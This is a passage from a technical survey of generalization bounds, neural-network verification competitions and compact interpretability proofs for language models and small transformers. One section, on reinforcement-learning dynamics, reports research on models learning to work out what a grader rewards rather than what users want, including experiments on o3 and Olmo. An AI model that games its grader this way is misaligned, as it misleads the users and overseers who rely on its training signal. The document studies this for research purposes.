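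*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a more recent bound that draws on interpretability. It measures a model's complexity by the features it activates from a fixed dictionary, instead of by its weights. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, whose measured loss was 7.37 bits. A loss of b bits is like guessing among 2^b equally likely tokens, so the measured loss corresponds to about 165 candidates and the guaranteed loss to about 29,000. For the larger Gemma-2B, the guarantee was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. These results used calibration sets of 200,000; with 32,000, the GPT-2 bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than random guessing. Even the guarantees that beat random guessing are far too weak to help anyone decide whether to deploy a model.

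*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) achieves much shorter descriptions by recording how to retrain a model instead of listing its weights. A student model generates candidate batches of text, using random numbers from a known seed. A teacher model picks one batch so that its picks follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on that batch. The description consists only of the picks. Anyone who has the student's starting weights and the seed can use it to repeat the training without the teacher. The number of bits needed to record each pick is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, so a pick takes few bits when the two nearly agree.

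This takes about one bit per weight for language models trained with the best balance of size and data, while the best rounding methods reach about four with little loss in performance. If a model has 20 training tokens per weight, a common ratio, and we treat the tokens as independent, which is only roughly right, the square root in the bound is 0.26 at four bits per weight and 0.13 at one bit. The bound multiplies this number by the range of the loss. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for models with billions of weights, and these bounds tighten as models grow because the description grows more slowly than the dataset. The guarantee covers the student, which is an approximate copy of the teacher.

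Guarantees become much tighter when the description only has to cover a small change to an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and each update makes successful answers more likely. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, with four billion weights, and proceeded in three steps:

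1. They trained a teacher with a large number of adjustable values, so that it could explore freely.
2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student could change the base model only through a very small set of numbers.
3. They rounded each of those numbers to one of five levels.

The bound counts only the bits in the final update, so the size of the teacher doesn't affect it. The model also chooses its tokens at random, which the usual proof doesn't allow for. Zhu, Alur and Kang therefore treat the random numbers as part of the input. Once those numbers are fixed, the answer depends only on the prompt and the weights.

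They computed bounds with δ = 0.05 for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, using about 439,000 to 2.5 million examples. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 percent above the base model's. On the three smaller datasets, the square-root term lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 7 to 8 percentage points. By the formula above, a reduction of that size corresponds to an update of very roughly 7,000 bits, or less than a kilobyte.

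Compression lowered accuracy, with the students keeping only 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy. The bound also does not count the size of the base model, on the assumption that the model was fixed independently of the examples. That assumption fails if Qwen's original training data included some of these maths or programming problems. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models orders of magnitude larger can be compressed as much as the method requires without losing accuracy. For comparison, the model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 501.3 billion weights.

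For a single finished model, an ordinary test set gives a better guarantee than bounds based on the training data. If nobody used the test examples to choose the model, the guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the model's description, so k = 0. With 10,000 examples, the excess is then only about 0.012. Bounds based on the training data are still useful for explaining why networks generalise, and for giving a guarantee when no fresh examples are available.

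These bounds also help when a test set is no longer independent. An AI agent doing machine-learning research may check its ideas against the same validation data thousands of times. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), the agent describes its strategy in a short message, and a second agent rebuilds the model from that message without seeing the data. A message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 1,700 bits, so with 10,000 validation examples the rebuilt model's true error exceeds its validation error by at most about 0.24. The bound covers only the rebuilt model, but if that model performs as well as the original, the first agent's success probably didn't depend on memorising the validation data.

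### When the data come from somewhere else

All these theorems assume that the examples a model receives in use come from the same source as the examples used to compute the bound. If the model's true error on that source is ε, and a new source makes no input more than c times as likely, then the error on the new source is at most cε. When ε is 1 percent, the error could rise to 10 percent if c is 10, and if c is 100 the limit is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

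An attacker who keeps sending one input that the model gets wrong can make c enormous. An input that made up a billionth of the training source, for example, now makes up all of the traffic. The original bound remains true, but it describes an average over inputs that the attacker isn't sending. A change in deployment can have the same effect without an attacker. A model trained on school mathematics may start to receive questions from engineers, or an online tool it relies on may start to return different replies. Zhu and colleagues exclude changing environments of this kind from their theorem.

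A second theorem covers inputs from a new source, but it needs a sample of labelled examples from that source. The result then doesn't depend on the description length, as with any untouched test set. This works for the engineers' questions once someone has collected and labelled enough of them. It helps less against an attacker, who can examine the finished model and choose inputs unlike any in the sample.

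The description-length bound also applies to safety if we count an error whenever the model does something forbidden, but the results are discouraging even without an attacker. If no error occurs in n examples, a sharper version limits the true rate to (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. An excess of a few percent is tolerable for accuracy on maths problems, but a system that takes millions of actions a day needs a much lower failure rate. To guarantee a rate below one in a million for a 7,000-bit update, we would need about 4.9 billion examples without a failure. An untouched test set would still need about three million.

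### What training will produce

The bounds above require a trained model. A theory that could predict the outcome of training would let engineers change the training before anything went wrong. The neural tangent kernel theorem predicts this outcome, but only for networks with quadrillions of neurons.

There is also a limit to how general such a theory can be. As Furman and colleagues explain, a network can compute parity (whether an odd number of some chosen inputs are 1), but gradient descent can't learn it efficiently without being told which inputs count. A correct theory therefore can't guarantee fast learning on every task a network can represent, and it has to identify what makes practical tasks easier.

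Most simplified models of deep learning don't help explain why some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn. Deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation functions, can't represent parity at all. Kernel methods, including the neural tangent kernel, take as much computation to evaluate a function as to learn it, so they have no functions of this kind. The tree tensor networks that Furman and colleagues study do have such functions. When one of these networks has half learned parity, it can get stuck at a point where the loss is almost flat in every direction, and the loss there gets flatter as the number of inputs grows.

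A theory of accuracy would still leave out much of what matters for safety. Two models can earn the same reward on every training task, one because it does what users want and the other because it works out what the grader will reward. They behave differently only when what the grader rewards differs from what users want. Predicting which one training will produce requires a theory of behaviour.

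Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose the beginnings of one in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They ask why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, uses measurable quantities to describe the training pressures behind these changes. They hope such measurements will give researchers a shared way to test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject, and help developers remove the causes of bad traits.

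The basic idea resembles natural selection, and a standard equation from evolutionary biology, the replicator equation, gives the simplest version of it. If a fraction p of a model's attempts show a trait, and those attempts earn on average s more reward than the others, then

dp/dt = s p (1 − p)

The trait spreads if s is positive and the trait is already present. It will spread even if it only tends to occur in successful attempts and doesn't cause the extra reward.

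Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds in it. At the start, one attempt in 100 uses a trick that works only in its own environment, and one in a million works out what the grader rewards, which succeeds everywhere. If all 20 rounds use the same environment, both strategies double 20 times and the trick stays 10,000 times as common. If each round uses a different environment with its own trick, each trick doubles once, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards doubles 20 times and ends up in about half of all attempts.

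The essay *Physics of RL* explored the same hypothesis in a mathematical toy model. In that model, even if reward-seeking starts out rarer, it still comes to dominate if training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on a log-log plot of reward-seeking's initial rarity against the variety in training. Like the calculation above, the model assumes that reward-seeking works about equally well everywhere and that narrow tricks don't transfer. Real training may not satisfy either condition.

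Apollo Research reports that the decomposition held up in experiments on several RL pipelines and models, which supports using it to measure why traits spread. Evidence on whether ordinary training makes models seek reward is mixed so far. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions followed the grader's preferences more. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The difference may come from the models or from how they were trained. Neither experiment tests the prediction about variety, because neither compared narrow and varied training with the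 same computing power.

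## Automated proofs about individual networks

A bound on a model's average error doesn't rule out individual inputs on which the model fails, and an attacker needs only one. Ruling them out requires a proof that the trained network satisfies a given property on every allowed input. Neural network verifiers are programs that search for such proofs automatically, without needing an explanation of what the network has learned.

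### Bounding and splitting

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. For the two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 1 for each ReLU and so 0 to 2 for the sum. It can't prove that f(x) is at most 1, because it doesn't track that both terms depend on the same x and so can't both be 1.

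Splitting the inputs at x = 0 solves the problem. On each half, interval arithmetic shows that one of the two ReLUs is 0, so the sum is at most 1. This proves the claim without requiring anyone to recognize that f is the absolute value. The choice of split matters, because after a split at 0.5, the left part still gives a bound of 1.5.

Interval bound propagation does the same calculation for a whole network, one layer at a time. If each input x_j of a layer lies within r_j of a centre c_j, then the sum b_i + Σ_j W_ij x_j lies within Σ_j |W_ij| r_j of b_i + Σ_j W_ij c_j. Applying ReLU to both ends of that range gives the input range for the next layer. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but the ranges can widen quickly. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example in which each step rotates a point by 45 degrees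 about the origin and brings it 15 percent closer. After ten steps, any set of starting points has shrunk to about a fifth of its size, but the computed ranges have grown to about six times their original width. They grow because each step encloses a tilted box in a larger upright one.

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the input. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable, meaning that it always passes z on or always returns zero, and it needs no approximation. Otherwise two straight lines enclose it:

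αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

For f, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and gives 1, which proves the claim without a split. The slightly imperfect network g(x) = ReLU(1.02x) + ReLU(−0.97x) has the upper line 0.025x + 0.995, which is at most 1.02, exactly the largest value g takes. Some verifiers instead use zonotopes, which also keep track of common causes by writing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1.

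Relaxation is not always enough. Suppose we want to prove that g stays within 0.05 of f. The two never differ by more than 0.03, but the relaxation bounds g from above and f from below separately, and it can only prove that g exceeds f by at most 0.995. If we split at zero, every neuron becomes stable. The difference is then exactly 0.02x on one side and 0.03x on the other, so the proof succeeds.

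Branch and bound automates this combination. The verifier first computes bounds for all allowed inputs. If the bounds are too loose, it picks an unstable neuron, treats "input at least zero" and "input at most zero" as separate cases, and computes new bounds for each. It repeats this for every case that remains open. Good bounds close most cases early, but with n unstable neurons there may be 2^n cases, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

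The best tools in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, combine linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics chips. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find the slopes α that give the tightest bounds. It uses a second set of adjustable numbers, β, to include the conditions from each split in the calculation.

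Other verifiers use a general solver. They write the network and the negation of the property as one set of constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. Reluplex (2017) extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs and split them only when necessary. Its successor is Marabou. Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a variable that is either 0 or 1. Dolcetti and colleagues call such methods complete, because with enough time they always return a proof or a counterexample. Incomplete methods, such as interval bounds without splitting, scale better but may return "unknown".

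### Robustness certificates

Most of these proofs concern robustness to small changes in the input. For a picture that the network assigns to class c, the claim is that c keeps the highest score if an attacker changes each pixel value by at most ε. The verifier must show that c's score minus each other class's score stays positive. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 lets each value move up or down by at most one level on the usual 256-level scale. A small colour picture with 3,072 values then has about 10^1465 possible versions, and a single certificate covers all of them.

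The certificate applies only to the neighbourhood of that one picture, so the next picture needs a new proof. It doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object. Researchers can describe some physical changes to a verifier, but the range of changes is often tiny. One set of claims in the 2026 competition covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. A certificate also doesn't show that the original answer was right, because even a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust.

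Randomised smoothing gives a similar guarantee without examining the network's interior. It builds a new classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most common class has probability p, which is more than one half. Then the new classifier gives the same answer for every input within a Euclidean distance of

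σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is a flat plane at right angles to the change. A change of length d then lowers p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half at exactly the distance above.

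Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so it must be estimated from a sample. If the network assigns the same class to 90.3 percent of 100,000 noisy copies, then p is at least 0.9 with 99.9 percent confidence. With σ = 0.25, this certifies a distance of 0.32, enough to cover a change of about one and a half brightness levels in every value of a 3,072-value picture. The remaining 0.1 percent is the chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is false. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Each answer requires running the network many times, and the noise usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

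### What the tools can prove

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same claims using rented computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2025, eight teams submitted tools for 16 regular and 9 extended sets of claims, and alpha-beta-CROWN won (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools. On the 24 regular sets that year, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers penalised one of its other answers as incorrect.

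A selection of alpha-beta-CROWN's results shows how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Weights | Claim | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice follows safety rules | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Paraphrases stay in the same class | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Class survives small pixel changes | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
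| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | Class survives small pixel changes | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | Class survives small pixel changes | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Class survives small pixel changes | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first checked these properties of the collision-avoidance networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims within the time limit, and alpha-beta-CROWN finished many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

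The overall figure of 94 percent is harder to interpret because almost a third of the claims concern the tiny sentence filters, and without them it is 91 percent. The organisers also accept sets that their proposers have filtered. The team behind the CIFAR-100 set left out pictures that a basic method could certify, so the 80 percent settled applies only to the remaining pictures. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but it has only 18 claims, some of which let an attacker change just one pixel.

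The transformer set has a different weakness. Its proposers removed nearly all the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that approved every claim would look perfect. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets, so its perfect score here is weak evidence.

The sentence filters come closest to a safety rule for a chatbot. Some detect when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and others detect medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the result. To define the allowed inputs, the proposers generated paraphrases of a sentence and took the smallest box containing their numbers. A proof therefore covers every generated paraphrase, but it does not check how the language model produces the numbers.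 A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. Many points inside the box also correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may never come up in practice.

### Uses in safety-critical systems

*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) is a systematic review of 46 papers published between 2020 and mid-2025, selected from 916 found in four digital libraries. It sorts the papers into eight families. Several families use the methods above. Others, such as runtime monitors and shields, check or override a network's decisions while it operates.

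Proofs about aviation networks often produce a map of where a property holds. Genin and colleagues studied a controller that issues climb and descent commands to avoid collisions. They divided the critical situations into small cubes, calculated the safe commands for each cube, and used a solver to check whether the controller always stays within them. This classified each cube as proved safe or potentially unsafe. Vidot and colleagues checked an avionics network whose output should move in only one direction when a certain input rises. Their method divides the input space into regions where this property always holds, never holds, or partly holds. An engineer could use such a map to decide where the network may operate and where a conventional system should take over.

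The review also covers networks that steer cars, label every pixel of a camera image or predict when aircraft parts will wear out. Samadi and colleagues flipped bits in a network's stored weights, as a hardware fault might, and used Marabou to find which safety properties no longer held. Nenchev verified a simplified version of a network for adaptive cruise control, which may not reproduce all of the original network's behavior.

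Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that the main problems are scaling to large models, combining verification with training, and a lack of real-world validation. They left out papers on cybersecurity, so their review has little on deliberate attacks.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

Certified training changes the loss to keep a verifier's bounds tight, which ordinary training does not do. For each training picture, the program bounds the network's scores over all pictures within ε of it. It then computes the loss for the worst case, in which the right class gets the lowest score the bounds allow and the other classes get the highest, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. According to Xie and Alanwar, most certified training relies on interval bounds. These are loose on ordinary networks, but certified training tightens them.

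Certified training greatly reduces accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image networks this way and ran the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per picture. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5 percent of the pictures correctly, and the verifier certified 66.0 percent as both correct and robust. With ε = 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2 percent correctly, and the verifier certified 35.5 percent. Ordinary networks, though often larger, exceed 95 percent accuracy on the same task. Dolcetti and colleagues note that this loss of accuracy limits the use of certified training in practice.

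Verification time is also becoming an obstacle. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4 percent, but had a lower certified score, at 60.3 percent. The lower score doesn't show that the wider network is less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 6.6 percent for the narrower network. If all the unfinished claims were true, the wider network would have the higher certified score.

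### Transformers and language models

Language models are built from transformers, which are harder to bound than the image networks above because their attention layers multiply together quantities that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. Bounds are still improving. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) verified many claims that earlier methods could not, and their method's advantage grew with network depth.

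Memory is a more practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools have to keep the weights and all the bound coefficients on a single chip. They adapted methods for training large models to spread the work across several chips.

Long inputs are also a problem, because verifiers for models that read text or other sequences usually treat each position as a further part of the network, so the computation required grows with the input's length. Xie and Alanwar avoid this for certain recurrent models, including Mamba, which compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. The certificates their method produces can cover any number of repetitions of a passage, even if an attacker alters each copy differently, and the computation required doesn't depend on the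 number of repetitions. They tested the method only on small models.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts to certify a complete language model, GPT-2, with 124 million weights. A certificate guarantees that the model's preferred next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples.

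These certificates are weaker than proofs because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 would have certified 54 percent, but the paper uses 2 because that removed the false certificates, leaving none in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good experimental evidence, but a proof would have to derive the factor from the network. The radius is also so small that the region probably contains no text other than the original.

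In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) formally bounded how much the values of a single layer in a larger language model can differ from those of a simpler network meant to stand in for it. They did this for GPT-2 and report that it also works for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. They used sampled paraphrases to set the allowed inputs to each layer, so the bounds are not guaranteed to cover every paraphrase.

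None of this comes close to a safety guarantee for a current model. Reflection AI's Beam has about 4,000 times as many weights as GPT-2. Keeping one next token unchanged is also a much weaker property than never helping with an attack. The latter property depends on whole conversations and has no agreed formal definition.

Ladner and Althoff want to verify a whole language model one block at a time. The separate proofs combine into one if all of each block's possible outputs lie within the inputs covered by the next block's proof. The bounds on each block's output are currently too wide for this. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the region they can verify is about five times too small.

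## Experiments that turn an explanation of a network into a proof

Automated verifiers don't need an explanation of how a network works, but most of their proofs cover only small changes to one input. Gross and colleagues wanted a compact proof about all of a network's inputs together. They chose a very simple task because they first wanted to know whether such a proof was possible.

### Finding the largest number

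The main experiment used the networks mentioned earlier, which pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, about 2.3 percent of all possible lists.

Each network is a tiny transformer with one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. It represents each number as 32 values. The attention layer scores each position in the list, mainly from the number there and the last number in the list. A position with score s gets a weight proportional to e^s, and the weights add up to 1. The layer takes the weighted average of what the four positions contribute, and the last number also makes a small contribution that bypasses attention. The result is a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

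In Gross and colleagues' explanation, the network gives most of its attention weight to the largest number and copies that number to the output. They found that increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the list 5, 21, 20, 10, the number 21 gets about 77 percent of the weight, and 20 gets almost all the rest. Each position's contribution to the output favours its own number, so the network outputs 21. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one list in 8,000 contains nothing larger. The order of the list hardly matters. When the researchers removed its effect on the attention scores, average accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent.

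### A bound that holds even if the explanation is wrong

The proof has two parts. The first is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running C on a particular network then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy, and the record of the run completes the proof. The mathematical argument is short and the same for every network, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the amount of computation C needs.

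The explanation helps people design C, but the argument doesn't depend on the explanation being true. If a network found the largest number in some other way, C would probably return a low value, but it could not return one that was too high.

Two gaps remain between this and a fully formal proof. Gross and colleagues wrote the argument as ordinary mathematics and only sketched some steps. They also ignored rounding, which they left for later work and expect existing methods to handle.

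### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The longest proof runs the network on all 64^4 lists, which takes an estimated 2^47 operations, or about 140 trillion.

The first shortcut works because attention takes an average. If several contributions each favour the right answer, their average does too. Checking lists made only of 50, 20 and 12, and lists made only of 50, 20 and 31, therefore covers the list 12, 50, 31, 20. The largest number and the last one are always included. That leaves at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, and C assumes the worst-case order for each. The average bound is 95.3 percent, with about four million times fewer operations.

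C must use more of the explanation to avoid working through all combinations of three numbers. Numbers well below the largest get very little weight, so C can group them and treat each one as the most harmful in the group. It counts a list as wrong if the second-largest number is too close to the largest. The average bound falls to 70.2 percent.

This proof also bounds parts of the network separately, so, like interval arithmetic, it can fail to account for two parts depending on the same number. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of that number from one part into the other before bounding them. Without this step, the bound would be only 34.9 percent.

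The last shortcuts concern the attention scores, which form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that might receive attention. If the explanation were exact, all the rows would be the same, and a single pattern that rises from left to right would describe the table. The real table comes close, with a main pattern about 620 times as strong as the next one, measured by singular values. C can therefore calculate with the main pattern and only bound the rest.

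| Proof | Average bound | Operations | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Also group the numbers well below the largest | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Also reduce the attention table to a pattern and a leftover | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Also do this for the last number's direct contribution | 61.0% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
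| Also use the cheapest limit on the attention leftover | 28.3% | 2^21 | 2^13 |

The proofs in the last three rows don't save any computation at this network size, since every proof from the third row down takes two to four million operations. Their advantage is that the number of operations needed for the parts they simplify grows more slowly as networks get larger.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. Two are the proofs in the first two rows, and the other 100 are the combinations of ten, five and two options for the later steps. They also trained another 604 networks, for lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. With 20 numbers, running the network on every list would take about 2^148 operations, which they estimate is 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The proof in the second row took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent. This is the paper's best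 evidence that a proof can replace a check that nobody could carry out.

These bounds are averages over random lists, so they are weaker as security guarantees. A bound of 95.3 percent on lists of four leaves the answer unproved for almost 800,000 lists, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong. But C works through the lists in groups, so it identifies which groups it has proved correct, and an operator could refuse all other lists.

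### Proof length as a measure of understanding

The last column of the table counts what Gross and colleagues call unexplained dimensions. These are the numbers someone would still have to look up to predict the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. Without any explanation, there are 2^30 of them, 64 scores for each of 64^4 lists. The second proof reduces this to 12,800, or roughly 2^14, which are the entries in three 64-by-64 tables and two 64-by-4 tables.

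Shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained, and the parts that were hard to shorten were those nobody understood well. For example, the network copies 64 different numbers through a representation with only 32 values. Gross and colleagues did not know how it does this, and they found no computationally efficient way to bound that step without multiplying out the matrices.

They also report that short proofs can help people understand a network. In one proof, they replaced the last number's direct contribution with its average over all possible last numbers. The bound hardly changed, which showed that this contribution barely depends on what the last number is. This is a small discovery, and they concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight.

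The second finding is that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. The 151 networks differ in how closely one pattern describes their attention table, and proofs that rely on this pattern generally gave higher bounds when the match was closer. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the bound was about 2 percentage points higher for each increase of 100 in the ratio of the main pattern's strength to the next one's. This ratio accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bound between networks, so other differences mattered at least as much.

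A comparison of all the strategies shows the opposite trend, in which more understanding goes with looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A proof that uses more of the explanation replaces more of the network with a simplified version, and each replacement loses some accuracy. An explanation should therefore be judged by the bound it gives for a proof of a given length.

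In the AXRP podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross describes mechanistic interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and proofs as a way to measure the compression. On this view, a proof is useful even if nobody needs the guarantee, because it shows how much of the network an explanation covers.

### Errors that add up

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Each matrix contains a strong pattern that the explanation covers, plus a leftover that looks like noise. The leftovers have little effect on the actual network because they mostly cancel, but a proof can't assume they cancel without showing why.

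For one network, Gross and colleagues calculated how much two entries in the same row of the leftover table can differ. The exact maximum, which requires multiplying the matrices, is about 1.8. A method that needs less computation handles part of the product separately and gives an upper limit of 5.7. The method that needs the least computation handles the matrices one at a time and gives a limit of 97, about 54 times the exact value, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

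A simplified calculation shows where such numbers come from. Suppose every entry of the four matrices is 1 or −1, and each multiplication adds 32 products, as it does in these networks. An entry of the final table is then the sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each 1 or −1. If the signs are random, the magnitude of the sum is typically about 181. A limit based only on the size of the entries has to allow for the worst case, which is 32,768. Each further matrix multiplies the worst case by 32 and the typical case by less than 6, so the gap widens with every component.

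Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If they are right, proof length is a flawed measure of understanding, because the noise around a network's algorithm would make the bound useless even for someone who knew the algorithm perfectly. They suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of the typical case, which would no longer be proofs. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, though it considers this work a useful step towards alternatives.

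### Judging between rival explanations

Proofs can also help when researchers disagree about how a network works. One such dispute concerned networks that are given two rearrangements of a set of objects and have to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in succession. With five objects, there are 120 possible answers. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks as multiplying matrices that represent the rearrangements. In 2024 Stander and colleagues instead explained them using cosets, which are sets of related rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to third place. They observed that a neuron's input weights are almost the same for all rearrangements in a coset.

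Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on this task and proposed a third explanation. Their verifier takes the weights and a written-out explanation, and works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of rearrangements, it finds a lower limit on how far the right answer's score lies above all the others in the idealised network.
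3. It finds an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. It counts the pair as proved if the first limit is larger than the second.

A wrong explanation leads to an idealised network that differs a lot from the real one, so the verifier proves few pairs or none. The verifier never returns an accuracy higher than the true one.

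In the new explanation, each neuron's weights come from a small set of points, and each rearrangement of the objects only shuffles the points within that set. For five objects, these can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The idealised network is so symmetrical that the right answer wins by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs, so a single run is enough to find that margin. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair.

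A verifier based on cosets proved nothing about any of the 100 networks. The verifier based on the new explanation gave an average lower bound on accuracy of 50.4 percent, but the bound was at least 95 percent for 45 networks and close to zero for about half.

Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not fit their explanation. In some, a quantity that should have been constant varied between neurons, and these networks also had a higher loss. Others lacked some of the necessary neurons. For the 55 networks without such deviations, the average bound was 91.7 percent. That average is biased somewhat upward, because the researchers looked for deviations mainly in networks whose bounds were already poor. Still, by examining the failed proofs, they found gaps in the explanation that they had not noticed before.

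The new explanation also solves a puzzle from the earlier work. Networks learn one of two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, although the two representations look equally complicated. According to Wu and colleagues, the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

The coset verifier's failure does not show that the coset explanation is false. Stander and colleagues' observation holds for all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined, but it leaves much about the weights unspecified. Many networks with the same property would give wrong answers, and a proof has to allow for the worst of them. Wu and colleagues wrote both verifiers and acknowledge that the bound from the coset verifier may be lower than necessary. A low bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a high bound is strong evidence for one. Wu and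 colleagues see proofs as a complement to experiments that change parts of a network. In this case, those experiments gave similar results even for a network that the coset explanation could not fit.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare several interpretability methods in *Evaluating Explanations*, using criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because the method directly rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements, so this assessment is not independent.

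### Explaining a layer of neurons

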